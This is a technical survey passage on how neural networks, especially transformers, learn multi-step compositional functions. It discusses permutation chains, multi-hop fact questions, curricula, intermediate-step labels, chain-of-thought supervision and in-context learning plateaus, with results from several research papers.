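| π₁ (hidden) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| σ₁ (input) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| π₂ (hidden) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| σ₂ (input) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the starting item is 1, π₁ sends it to 3, σ₁ sends 3 to 2, π₂ sends 2 to 1, and σ₂ sends 1 to 3, so the label is 3. The learner receives only the two input rows, the starting item and the label. The next example has the same hidden rows but new input rows.

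### Solving a chain by doubling

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* lets every position pick out other positions and copy information from them. Here the input has kN positions, one for each entry of the permutations. In the example, position (2, 1) holds the entry for item 1 in σ₂, which is 3.

The first layer computes one hop from every starting point. Position (1, 1) copies the 2 at position (1, 3), because π₁ sends 1 to 3. At the same time, position (2, 2) copies the 3 at position (2, 1), because π₂ sends 2 to 1.

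The second layer joins the hops. Position (1, 1) now holds a 2, so it copies the answer, 3, from position (2, 2).

Each further layer doubles the length of the chain by joining two chains from the layer below. The network therefore needs log₂(k) + 1 layers to follow k hops, which is 5 layers for 16 hops and 11 for 1,024. Doubling works because the layer below computes a chain from every item, so the second half is available wherever the first half ends.

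Only the first layer has to store the hidden permutations. The later layers look up where the next stretch of the chain leads, a task that is the same whatever the permutations are.

### Why long chains alone are so hard to learn from

A transformer can solve the task, but Wang and colleagues prove that a statistical-query learner, which sees only approximate averages over the data, can't learn it efficiently from k-fold examples alone. The learner needs at least N^Ω(k) queries or answers accurate to within N^−Ω(k), where Ω(k) means at least some constant times k. An average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n, so either the computation or the number of examples has to grow exponentially with k. However, on the order of kN log N examples are enough in principle.

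The proof uses a formula for how much a partly correct guess helps. Suppose a learner guesses all the hidden permutations and gets aᵢ of the N entries of πᵢ right. Its predictions are then right more often than chance (1/N) by

(N − 1)/N × (a₁ − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (a_k − 1)/(N − 1)

A fully correct permutation contributes a factor of 1. A permutation with exactly one correct entry, which is what random guessing gives on average, contributes a factor of zero. In the example above, a learner that knew π₁ perfectly and had one entry of π₂ right would predict the label correctly a third of the time, which is no better than chance. As with parity, partial knowledge barely helps predict the label. If N is 5, k is 16 and the learner has three of the five entries right in every permutation, it beats chance by only about one part in 80,000.

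With k = 16 and N = 5, there are about 2 × 10³³ possible sets of hidden permutations. Each label rules out about four fifths of the remaining wrong sets, so about 50 examples are usually enough to leave only the right one, but nobody could search through all the possible sets to find it.

One-hop examples are much easier to use. If one hop from item 1 leads to 2, and σ₁ sends 3 to 2, then π₁ must send 1 to 3. Each one-hop example reveals one hidden entry this way, and about 400 random ones would be enough to reveal all 80 entries. As with the light bulbs, learning the components takes more examples but far less search.

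As with parity, the lower bound doesn't cover methods that work on individual examples. Wang and colleagues also call its link to gradient descent heuristic, because the bound allows worst-case errors in the averages, whereas real sampling errors are random.

### Training on shorter chains

Wang and colleagues prove two positive theorems. Both use chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k hops. A chain may start at any of the k hidden permutations, and one that runs past the last permutation continues from the first.

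In staged training, the network first gets one-hop examples, then two-hop, then four-hop, and so on. Each stage consists of one gradient step on the attention weights and one on the output weights. Training for k = 16 therefore takes five stages and ten steps.

In mixed training, the network trains on all the lengths from the beginning, and the loss is the sum of the losses on each length. Training takes log₂(k) + 1 steps on the attention weights and then one step on the output weights.

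The guarantee is the same for both. With at least on the order of k⁴N⁶ examples of each length, ignoring logarithmic factors, the trained network will with high probability give close to the right answer on every possible input.

For k = 16 and N = 5, k⁴N⁶ is about a billion, far more than the 400 one-hop examples a purpose-built method would need. As with Baxter's bound, the growth rate is more informative than the number. Doubling k multiplies k⁴N⁶ by 16 but squares N^k.

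### How the mixture creates its own curriculum

Why mixed training works is less obvious, since it doesn't present the short chains first. A layer can't begin to learn until the layer below it has learned, so the network still learns the short chains before the long ones.

All the attention weights start at zero, so each position attends equally to all positions and copies their average. The second layer therefore receives the same average at every position. Changing where it attends doesn't change the output, so the gradient of its attention weights is zero. The same is true of every later layer. Only the first layer reads the input itself, where the positions differ, so only the first layer learns.

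After that step the first layer outputs one-hop results, which differ from position to position. The second layer's choice of where to look now affects the answer, so it gets a gradient, while the third layer still finds only averages. Training a network on chains of up to eight hops goes like this:

| Gradient step | Layer that learns | Examples that it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | One hop |
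| 2 | Second | Two hops |
| 3 | Third | Four hops |
| 4 | Fourth | Eight hops |

Layers that have already learned stay almost unchanged because their attention is concentrated on a single position, and a small change in the weights hardly moves it. The eight-hop examples are in the data from the beginning but have essentially no effect until the fourth step.

In practice these gradients are only close to zero. Attention never concentrates entirely on one position, and the small remainder passes into later layers, where large gradient steps amplify it. The error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but the proof still holds because there are only log₂(k) + 1 steps and a moderately larger step size makes the initial error small enough.

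### Tests and simplifications

Wang and colleagues first tested the two procedures on networks built exactly as in the theorems, with N = 5. With staged training, a five-layer network learned chains of 16 hops perfectly, and its loss on each length fell to zero after the corresponding stage. With mixed training, a four-layer network learned chains of eight hops perfectly.

A standard transformer, trained with a standard method, learned the four-hop task from 100,000 examples divided equally among one, two and four hops. Each input began with the number of hops, which served as the context cue. Another transformer trained only on four-hop chains didn't learn the task.

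This last test matters because the networks in the theorems have several advantages that ordinary ones lack:

- Attention has one set of weights that decides where to look and another, the *value matrices*, that decides what to copy. Wang and colleagues fix the value matrices in advance. These matrices contain no information about the hidden permutations, but if they started at zero in this setting they would get no gradient, so something else would have to start them off.
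- Each layer writes its result in its own reserved place, and each chain length has its own output weights that read from that place. The network therefore doesn't have to discover which layer should handle which length.
- Each layer learns in a single very large step, whereas ordinary training takes many small ones.
- The number of hops is always a power of two. Wang and colleagues expect a similar proof to work for other lengths if the network has room to store results for every length up to k.

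The mixture helped even the standard transformer, which had none of the first three advantages. But four hops is a short chain, and the test doesn't show how the benefit grows with length.

### Questions about memorised facts

In the k-fold task, half of the information is in the input, but language models often have to combine facts that are all in memory. For example, a model may have to answer the two-hop question "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" when it has learned only that Jennifer's instructor is Robert and who Robert's teacher is. The model could write down "Robert" before answering, but researchers can also require it to answer immediately.

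Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch on such questions. Their larger data set had 500 invented people in five groups of 100, with 20 relations leading from each person to people in the next group. The training data always included all the single facts. The researchers then increased the number of questions until the model got more than 80% of new ones right:

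| Hops | Possible questions | Questions needed without shorter ones | Questions needed with a curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 or fewer | |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 100,000 |

The numbers are approximate because Yao and colleagues increased the data in large steps. The model scored 6% with a million four-hop questions and 100% with two million.

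The model in the last column trained on two-hop questions first, then on two- and three-hop questions together, and finally on all three lengths. This curriculum cut the number of four-hop questions needed by a factor of 20. The shorter questions add to the total, but only 840,000 different two- and three-hop questions can start from the same group of people, so the curriculum should still need less than half as many questions overall.

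Mixing all the lengths from the start gave only modest gains, and four-hop questions still needed two million examples. This is worse than the theorem on mixtures might suggest, but GPT-2 doesn't have a layer reserved for each length.

Four-hop questions need so much data mainly because 20 possible relations at each hop make 160,000 combinations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 400 combinations remained, as many as in the two-hop task. The model then learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples, even though it still had to combine four facts.

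Yao and colleagues also examined a model that had learned four hops. They replaced its internal values at one layer with values from a question that had a different person at one point in the chain, and measured how much the answer changed. Changing the first person affected the answer most in the first layer, and changing the second affected it mainly in the second and third, so the model was following the chain one person at a time. In the models trained with a curriculum, the lookup for the first hop appeared early in training, and later stages added the others on top of it.

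This takes more layers than doubling. In the k-fold task, the input lists every entry of every permutation, so the network can join later hops in advance. A question about Jennifer names each relation only once, without listing the people it connects. Yao and colleagues prove that for a network of fixed width, the number of layers must in the worst case grow in proportion to the number of hops, as long as the positions the network attends to don't depend on the person in the question. For a network as wide as GPT-2, though, the bound for four hops is far below one layer, so the evidence at this scale comes from the measurements.

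### Knowing the facts is not enough

In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the model could combine facts in new ways once it had seen enough chains. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested whether a model can also do this for people who have never appeared in a chain. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, a friend, an enemy and so on. All appeared in single-fact biographies, but only some appeared in text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend.

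Without two-hop text in its training data, GPT-2 correctly answered about 97% of single-fact questions and about 1% of two-hop questions. The best mixture of two-hop text raised accuracy on two-hop questions to 76% for people who had appeared in that text, but it stayed at 1% for everyone else. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed near 1% for both groups.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts. The k-fold transformer learns a general method, but it isn't tested this way, because its one-hop examples and longer chains cover the same hidden permutations.

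The extra text also reduced single-fact accuracy for the people it left out, from 97% to 82% with the best mixture, probably because their biographies made up a smaller share of each batch.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a similar failure in larger models, including GPT-4o. After further training on invented facts, the models couldn't combine two of them without writing out the intermediate step. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they had already learned from ordinary text.

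### Larger models trained on ordinary text

Ordinary text contains many chains of facts, but they aren't arranged by length. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports how well models trained on such text learn to follow these chains. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on up to a trillion tokens (pieces of words). The test gave three people's birth years, then three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for a birth year. Even the largest models didn't reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added.

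Leading commercial models did better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer immediately. These were some of the results at the start of 2026:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
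| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no information but give the model more positions to compute with. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt couldn't switch off that model's written reasoning directly and sees a small chance that some of it went undetected.

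The improvement since GPT-4 is large, but it isn't clear evidence for any particular account of how models learn chains. The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check how many chains the models saw or how long they were.

### When a long chain has a shortcut

Transformers can learn some long chains without training on intermediate lengths. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a single large graph in which many separate paths lead out from a central node. The training data interleaved individual links with some complete paths. At test time, the model was given the end node of a path it had never seen in full and had to name every node on that path, starting from the centre.

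The models found the first node after the centre even on very large graphs, although it should be the hardest to find. Finding it link by link means tracing the entire path back from its end, and the training data contained no examples of partial paths from which to learn this gradually.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the models had stored the graph as something like a map. Nodes on the same path had similar internal representations, although most pairs of these nodes had never appeared as a link. The models could therefore find the right first node with one comparison instead of a long series of lookups.

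A map of this kind is possible because the links never change. But in the k-fold task, the input permutations are new in every example, so the network has no fixed arrangement to memorise. The number of steps in a function's definition therefore doesn't reliably show how difficult it is when the network can reach the answer another way.

### Curricula that a learner can make for itself

Yao and colleagues' curriculum required someone to supply shorter questions. When every step follows the same rule, a learner can make its own shorter questions, because any stretch of a long computation is a shorter example. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses computations of this type, such as keeping a running total for T steps that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

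In one version, the learner can request the correct state, called a label, at any step it chooses. Labelling every step of a T-step computation takes T labels. Rajaraman and colleagues give a method that learns short stretches, joins them and uses the results to choose which labels to request next. The number of labels it needs grows more slowly than any positive power of T.

In another version, the learner starts with a model that can already solve short stretches some of the time, and a checker marks each final answer right or wrong. Suppose the model gets ten steps right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets 1,000 steps right about once in 38,000 attempts, so a learner trained only on the full problem would almost never have a correct answer to learn from. With the curriculum, the model needs to be reasonably good only at the short stretches. The proofs assume that each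 state depends only on the previous state and the current input. This isn't true of language models in general, although a state can stand for a whole block of text.

A curriculum can also keep the problem at full length and gradually remove the intermediate steps shown in the examples. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes transformers learning computations of 15 to 25 steps this way. Training failed when the examples gave only the final answers. It succeeded when they at first included every intermediate state and the researchers then gradually removed these states until the network gave the answer directly. In some cases this worked even with a single layer.

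*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for parity, building on Wang and colleagues' analysis. It splits the k bits of a parity into pairs, pairs of pairs and so on. In the first stage, the training examples include the parity of every group. Each later stage blanks out one more level, starting with the smallest groups, and trains one more layer to work without it. After log₂(k) stages (four for 16 bits), the transformer computes the whole parity in one pass. The number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

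## Labelling the intermediate steps

Huang and colleagues start training with examples that all include the parity of each group of bits as well as the final answer. The learner gets the values of many functions for the same input, instead of separate examples of each function, so it needs no context cue.

### An image task that needed hints

*Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016) describes an early test of such labels, which the two first reported in 2013. Each image is 64 by 64 black or white pixels, divided into 64 square blocks. Three of the blocks each contain a small shape, which can be any of ten kinds, in either of two sizes, and rotated by any multiple of 90 degrees. The task is to say whether all three shapes are the same kind.

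Their network has two parts. The lower part processes one block at a time, with the same parameters for every block, and produces 11 numbers for each. The upper part takes the numbers for all 64 blocks and gives the answer. For the version with hints, they first trained the lower part to name the shape in each block (or "empty"), and then trained the upper part to answer the question. For the version without hints, they trained both parts together on the answer alone. These were the error rates on new images:

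| Training images | With hints | Same design without hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

Most of the other methods tested had error rates close to the 50% expected from guessing. After a lot of tuning, a larger network without hints reached an error rate of 6.7% with 80,000 images.

The network needed the hints only briefly. After one pass through 40,000 images with hints, it still had an error of 39%. Gülçehre and Bengio then continued training it without hints, and by the 18th pass it made no errors on the test images. Michaud and colleagues' networks also needed the components to learn the composite, but not to keep it.

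The size of the saving depends on what we count. An image with hints has 65 labels, one for each block and one for the answer, so 40,000 images have 2.6 million. A network without hints still had an error of 27.5% after training on about a million different images. The hints therefore saved images but not labels. (The extra labels cost nothing here, because the program that draws the images knows where it put each shape.)

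Gülçehre and Bengio thought their results supported the idea that people learn abstract concepts with hints from others and would rarely discover them alone. They left open whether a network could eventually learn the task without hints. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, showed that it could. They used a plain network with about 1.5% as many parameters, and training techniques that had since become common, such as rescaling the values in each layer. The network reached an error of 1% with 80,000 images, and they report perfect accuracy with 486,000. Even the original design made progress when they trained it for more than a thousand passes through the data.

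They also set a harder task, in which a network has to determine whether eight symbols in an image form matching pairs. None of the standard image networks they tried got above 92% accuracy after 100 million images. A new design, which adds up the evidence for each type of symbol across the image, reached 100% without any intermediate labels. A suitable architecture can therefore partly replace hints, and failure in experiments doesn't prove that a task can't be learned.

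### A hierarchy of labels

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves that labels for intermediate functions can make very complicated functions learnable. In this setting, each example is an input with n yes-or-no labels that form a hierarchy. First-level labels are simple functions of the input, and each higher-level label is a simple function of labels on lower levels. For a picture, "this pixel is red" might be on the first level, "curved line" on the second and "leaf" on the third.

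"Simple" here means a *polynomial threshold function*. If we write yes as +1 and no as −1, such a function multiplies small groups of values together, gives each product a weight and adds everything up. The answer is yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative:

| Function | Total |
|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| What most of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ |
| Whether x₁ and x₂ agree | x₁x₂ |

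The degree, K, is the largest number of values in any product. A function's degree can't exceed its number of yes-or-no inputs, so every two-input gate is simple. A parity on 16 bits has degree 16 because it needs a product of all 16, so it is not simple.

Rivest and Sloan's tax rule fits this definition if the seven facts also count as labels. Gates 1 to 3 are then on the first level, gates 4 and 5 on the second, gate 6 on the third and gate 7 on the fourth.

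Daniely proves that gradient descent can train a deep network, one layer at a time, to predict all the labels correctly on almost every input. The number of examples, the network size and the training time grow only polynomially with the number of labels and the input size if K is fixed. Using the method requires knowing roughly how many levels there are and how complicated each step is, but not which labels are on which level.

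The hierarchy can have many levels, so the output of any circuit of moderate size can be one of the labels. According to Daniely, earlier proofs for networks trained by gradient descent, including one for composing permutations, covered only functions that much shallower circuits can compute.

### How the proof works

The proof uses a *residual network*, in which each layer passes on the values it receives and adds a correction to them. The corrections start at zero, so a layer changes nothing until it is trained.

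Each layer first combines its inputs using fixed random weights, which produces many random features. Training then adjusts only how much each feature contributes to each label. The loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

A weighted sum of enough random features can approximate any low-degree polynomial, so the first layer can learn the first-level labels. But its outputs may be too weak for the second layer to learn the second-level labels in the same way. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both yes, and the first layer outputs 0.2 for each instead of 1. The total for x₁ AND x₂ is then 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, which gives the wrong answer.

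Further layers correct this by strengthening the outputs. The polynomial 1.5x − 0.5x³ moves positive values towards 1 and negative values towards −1. Applied repeatedly to 0.2, it gives 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80 and 0.94. After three rounds the total for AND is 0.61 + 0.61 − 1 = 0.22, so the answer is right. A layer could apply this polynomial almost exactly, and training finds a correction that reduces the loss by at least roughly as much. Once the first-level outputs are strong enough, the next layer can learn the second-level labels, and the process repeats up the hierarchy.

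As in Wang and colleagues' proof for transformers, the order of learning comes from the structure of the problem rather than from a teacher. Every layer trains on all the labels, but a label becomes learnable only once its parts are available.

The guarantee requires an enormous network. For gates with two inputs and a million training examples, the formula gives about 4,600 layers for each level of the hierarchy. The bound on the number of examples is even larger, since it includes a factor of 256⁸, or about 18 quintillion. Daniely expects that the bounds are far from the best possible.

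### A teacher who knows only part of the method

People can recognise a car without being able to say how. Daniely models this with a hidden circuit that represents the teacher's brain. Each level has d units, and each unit depends on at most K units in the level below. The function to be learned depends on a few units in the top level.

Examples of that function alone may not be enough to learn it, because the circuit could compute a cryptographic function. Like Valiant's evidence about circuits, this argument assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that recognising cars is one of the hard functions.

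If the teacher could describe the whole circuit, there would be nothing left to learn. Daniely considers an intermediate case, called a "brain dump", in which the teacher gives the target label and also labels whatever else seems relevant, such as wheels, windows, dark areas and curves. In the model, each extra label is a majority vote among k randomly chosen units on one level, where k is odd and each unit's vote may be reversed at random. The units and reversals are chosen before training and stay the same for every example.

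The learner can work out each unit's value from the votes without ever seeing it directly. Suppose each vote has three members. For any given member, the other two disagree half the time, so that member decides the result. The rest of the time the other two agree and decide the result, which matches the given member half the time. The result therefore agrees with any given member three times in four. With 100 units and 1,000 votes on a level, each unit takes part in about 30 votes, of which 22 or 23 typically agree with it. Adding up those votes, after flipping the reversed ones back, reveals the unit's value.

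Votes on the next level depend on these units and so are simple functions of the votes below. The extra labels therefore form a hierarchy, and the main theorem applies to them.

This takes many labels. The number needed on each level is a little more than

k² × d × log(number of possible inputs)

leaving out constants and smaller factors. For 100 units per level, three members per vote and inputs of 100 bits, that is 9 × 100 × 69, or about 62,000 labels per level for every example. If the teacher could label the units directly, 100 would be enough.

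The votes also have to cover every level. If a level is missing, a label just above the gap may depend on K² labels from the level just below it, instead of K. For K = 2, this raises the degree from 2 to 4. With 100 labels, that multiplies the part of the bound that depends on the number of labels by 100 million.

### From the theorem to real data

The theorem assumes that every example has all its labels, but interleaved data give only one label per example. Daniely points out that ordinary data sets also leave out labels. A photograph may be labelled "dog" but not "animal", although both are true. It is easy to design an efficient method for single labels, which could work upwards from the first level, as Panigrahy and Zhang proposed, and fill in the missing labels as it goes. But it is an open problem whether gradient descent on a neural network can do this, so the theorem only partly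 supports their claim.

The theorem also departs from ordinary practice by training the network one layer at a time, with a loss designed for the purpose. Practitioners usually train all the layers together with a standard loss function. Daniely thinks training them together probably works better, since later layers can start using a feature as soon as it is good enough, but joint training is harder to analyse.

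Intermediate labels aren't always necessary. Ren, Dandi and Lee (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, prove that a deep network can learn the random hierarchy model, Cagnetta and colleagues' grammar-like task, from the final labels alone. In their proof, the network also learns one layer at a time. This works because the final label gives the intermediate layers a clear enough signal, which a parity's label does not.

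Daniely suggests that the theorem may help explain large language models. People have filled the internet with text and images that implicitly label a huge number of things, from very simple to very complex, and these labels probably form a hierarchy. This is a conjecture, since the paper includes no experiments and lists testing whether real data have such a hierarchy as future work. Even if they do, a web page labels only a few of the things that are true of its contents, so the gap between having one label and having all of them matters here too.

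### Writing the steps out

Text can also contain intermediate labels in a more direct form, as written reasoning. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, studied this with parities on half of the bits in an input. They had a network write out the parities of nested groups of relevant bits, as in Huang and colleagues' examples, and then the answer. Suppose the input is 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 and the relevant bits are the first, fourth, sixth and seventh:

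| Step | Values combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bits 1 and 4 (1 and 1) | 0 |
| 2 | Bits 6 and 7 (0 and 1) | 1 |
| 3 | Steps 1 and 2 (0 and 1) | 1 |

The network trains on the whole sequence, 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 followed by 0 1 1. No step depends on more than two earlier values, however long the parity is. During training, the network gets the correct earlier steps even when its own would have been wrong, a technique called *teacher forcing*. During testing, it gets only the input and has to use its own earlier steps.

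An early mistake could then spoil the answer, but Wies and colleagues show that the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the separate steps, each measured when the earlier steps are correct. For a parity on 16 bits, which has 15 steps, an error rate of 0.1% per step gives a final error rate of at most 1.5%.

They prove that a simple recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, can learn these parities in a polynomial number of updates if it trains on the intermediate steps. Without those steps, full gradient descent needs exponentially many updates. They find a similar difference in a transformer the size of BERT, an early language model. On 32-bit inputs, it learned nothing from the answers alone in over two million training iterations, but learned the task easily when it was also given the intermediate parities.

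The same proof covers every function that a computer can compute efficiently, with the gates of a circuit as the steps. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves a similar result for a much weaker learner, which predicts each item using only a linear function of the sequence so far. Both results require someone to supply the right steps.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, show how the steps change the gradient. They write bits as +1 and −1, so the correct value of a step is the product of two earlier values. The product of all three values is therefore always +1, and over 100,000 examples these products add up to 100,000. For a wrong pair, the products are +1 and −1 about equally often, so they typically add up to about 300 in either direction. The gradient for the attention weights contains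 these sums, so the two right positions stand out. Kim and Suzuki prove that with teacher forcing, a one-layer transformer can learn any parity in a single gradient step, using slightly more than d² examples for inputs of d bits (ignoring constants).

They then tested more ordinary training on a parity of 32 out of 64 bits, with 100,000 examples:

| Labels | Earlier steps that the network builds on | Final answer |
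|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Its own | No better than chance |
| All steps | Its own | No better than chance |
| All steps | The correct ones | Learned |
| All steps | Its own, with a filter | Learned |

The second row shows that labelling the steps isn't enough alone. The network got better at the steps on average, but errors in early steps carried over into later ones, and the last step is uninformative unless every step below it is right. The filter prevents this by checking for steps whose output is nearly the same for every input, which means the network hasn't learned them yet, and blanking out the steps that follow. With the filter, the network learned one level at a time.

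These parities are hard to learn partly because the learner has to find out which bits matter, but writing out the steps can help even when every bit matters. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of an entire input when the transformer writes out its steps, and a much less favourable one when it doesn't.

Wies and colleagues label a number of steps proportional to the length of the input, and they leave open whether a fixed number could help as much. If the labels are partial parities, the leap suggests that it couldn't. For example, three such labels and the answer must together introduce all the relevant bits, so for a parity on 64 bits at least one of the four must introduce 16 or more at once. A different kind of label might do better, such as one that records whether most of the relevant bits are ones. This label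 correlates with each of those bits separately, so it could reveal them all by itself, although the network would still have to learn to compute their parity.

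## Tasks that share only the skill of learning from context

A network that has learned the parity of bits 1 and 4 stores those positions in its parameters, and it would need more training to compute the parity of bits 3 and 6. Language models, however, can pick up a function without further training. Given the text "3 → 7, 5 → 11, 10 → 21, 4 →", a capable model continues with 9, because the three examples follow the rule "double the number and add 1". Researchers call this *in-context learning* and call the text the model receives a *prompt*.

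Researchers study learning from context by training small transformers from scratch on prompts made of inputs and outputs. Each prompt uses a new function, so memorising particular functions doesn't help, and the network has to learn how to work out the function from the prompt. Its loss typically stays on a long plateau and then drops suddenly. *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) found that the plateau is much shorter when a network learns several kinds of function at once.

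### Six kinds of function in one batch

A task in this experiment is a whole class of functions. Each input consists of ten numbers or ten bits, and each prompt contains 120 inputs with their outputs. The weights or the relevant bits change from prompt to prompt. The last three columns give the average number of training steps before the network left the plateau:

| Task | Function to work out from the prompt | Alone | With one other task | With all five others |
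|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit parity | Parity of two of the bits | Over 1,000,000 | 26,500 | 2,300 |
| Three-bit parity | Parity of three of the bits | Over 1,000,000 | 60,300 | 3,200 |
| Linear regression | A weighted sum of the numbers | 35,600 | 13,800 | 1,900 |
| Sparse linear regression | A weighted sum of three of the numbers | 33,800 | 17,500 | 1,900 |
| Quadratic regression | A weighted sum of products of two numbers | 17,100 | 9,900 | 2,400 |
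| Leaky ReLU regression | A weighted sum, halved if it is negative | 9,700 | 3,700 | 1,900 |

Kim and colleagues scaled the losses so that every task's plateau was at about 1. They counted a network as having left the plateau when its average loss over 100 steps fell below 0.8. Learning finished soon afterwards. For example, the network trained on all six tasks had learned linear regression by step 2,400 and three-bit parity by step 5,000.

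A parity on two *fixed* bits out of ten would be easy to learn, since there are only 45 possible pairs. Here the pair is different in each prompt, so the network has to learn how to find it.

Every training step used 64 prompts regardless of the number of tasks, so with six tasks each got ten or eleven. Learning linear regression alone took about 2.3 million prompts. Learning it in the six-task mixture took about 20,000 linear regression prompts and 100,000 prompts from the other five tasks. The mixture therefore needed far less data, even counting the other tasks' prompts.

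How much mixing shortens training is less certain. Kim and colleagues also tried an uneven mixture of five tasks, in which one task got half of the prompts and the others an eighth each. The network left the plateau on every task within about 3,000 steps. But there, linear regression alone took only 2,800 steps, not 35,600, and mixing reduced this to 2,000. It isn't clear why the two figures for isolated training differ so much. The result for the parities is more secure, because networks trained on them alone failed to learn them in both comparisons.

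The effect also appeared in Mamba and Hyena, two types of network that process sequences without attention. In a test with real words, a transformer had to work out from five examples which of four words to pick. The plateau lasted over 180,000 steps when the transformer trained on this task alone, but only 3,200 steps when it also trained on a version with two words to choose from.

### What the network has learned on the plateau

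On the plateau, a network's accuracy on two-bit parity is about 55%, slightly above chance. It can reach this without knowing which two bits matter. If an input has five ones and five zeros, 25 of the 45 possible pairs contain one of each, so "odd" is the better guess. If an input has a single one and nine zeros, 36 of the 45 pairs contain only zeros, so "even" is right 80% of the time. Guessing the more common parity for each input gives an average accuracy of 55%.

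Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in the other tasks they checked. When the weights in linear regression averaged 1, the network's output on the plateau was close to the plain sum of the inputs, whatever weights the prompt's examples implied. In a mixture, the network uses the examples to identify the task, but then gives the best fixed answer for that task instead of working out the particular function.

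Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, produced a similar plateau with a much simpler problem. Each six-character string had several possible answers (20, for example), and two extra characters determined which was correct. The network soon learned to spread its predictions evenly over the 20 answers, ignoring the extra characters. After thousands of steps, it began to use them for nearly all the strings at about the same time. Halfway through the plateau, it had not solved any of the 200 strings that Sahasrabudhe sampled. This suggests that the network was learning one mechanism for all the strings, although most of these results come from single runs.

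Partial solutions like these can slow training because the gradient near them is small. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) shows that when networks learn to predict the next symbol from several previous ones, solutions that use fewer of those symbols lie near points where the gradient is zero.

### A step that every task needs

Kim and colleagues suggest that each task has a step it shares with the others and a part of its own. The shared step is hard to learn and causes the plateau, and training on several tasks makes it easier to learn.

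To test this, they trained a network on one task until it left the plateau, and then switched it to another task. The second plateau was generally shorter than it would have been from a random start, so the first task had taught the network something that the second one needed. (The order of tasks can matter too. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which adding harder tasks gradually, while keeping the easier ones, tended to work best.)

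This transfer doesn't fully explain why mixing is so fast. Training on several tasks must also speed up learning the common step itself. If the network learned that step from the easiest task and then reused it for the others, the mixture should take at least about as long as the easiest task alone. That task, leaky ReLU regression, took 9,700 training steps by itself, but the six-task mixture left the plateau on every task within 3,200.

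Kim and colleagues reproduced this speedup in a simpler network with no prompts. It had to learn 15 outputs, all computed from the same ten hidden features of the input. The plateau was much shorter when the outputs combined the features in different ways than in similar ways. They attribute this to different tasks giving the network several "views" of what the tasks share. Tripuraneni and colleagues' diversity condition is related, but it concerns how many examples are needed, not how long training takes.

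Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyse the effect mathematically in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, using linear regression and a simplified single-layer transformer. Each of two tasks draws its lists of weights from its own set of directions, and the two sets partly overlap. They compare this pair with a single task that covers all the same directions evenly.

A direction that belongs to both tasks comes up twice as often as the others, so it has a stronger effect on the gradient and the network learns it first. This also increases a parameter that scales the network's whole output, which makes the remaining directions quick to learn. If κ is the share of directions that belong to both tasks, the plateau with two tasks, compared with the plateau for the single task, is approximately

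(1 + κ) / (1 + √κ)

times as long. With 12 directions of which two are shared, κ is 1/6 and the ratio is about 0.83. With no shared directions the ratio is 1, so mixing saves nothing.

This formula allows a saving of at most 17%, whereas Kim and colleagues found that adding just one other task shortened the plateau for linear regression by 61% on average. The theory gives a reason why a shared part should help, but something else must account for most of the speedup in larger networks.

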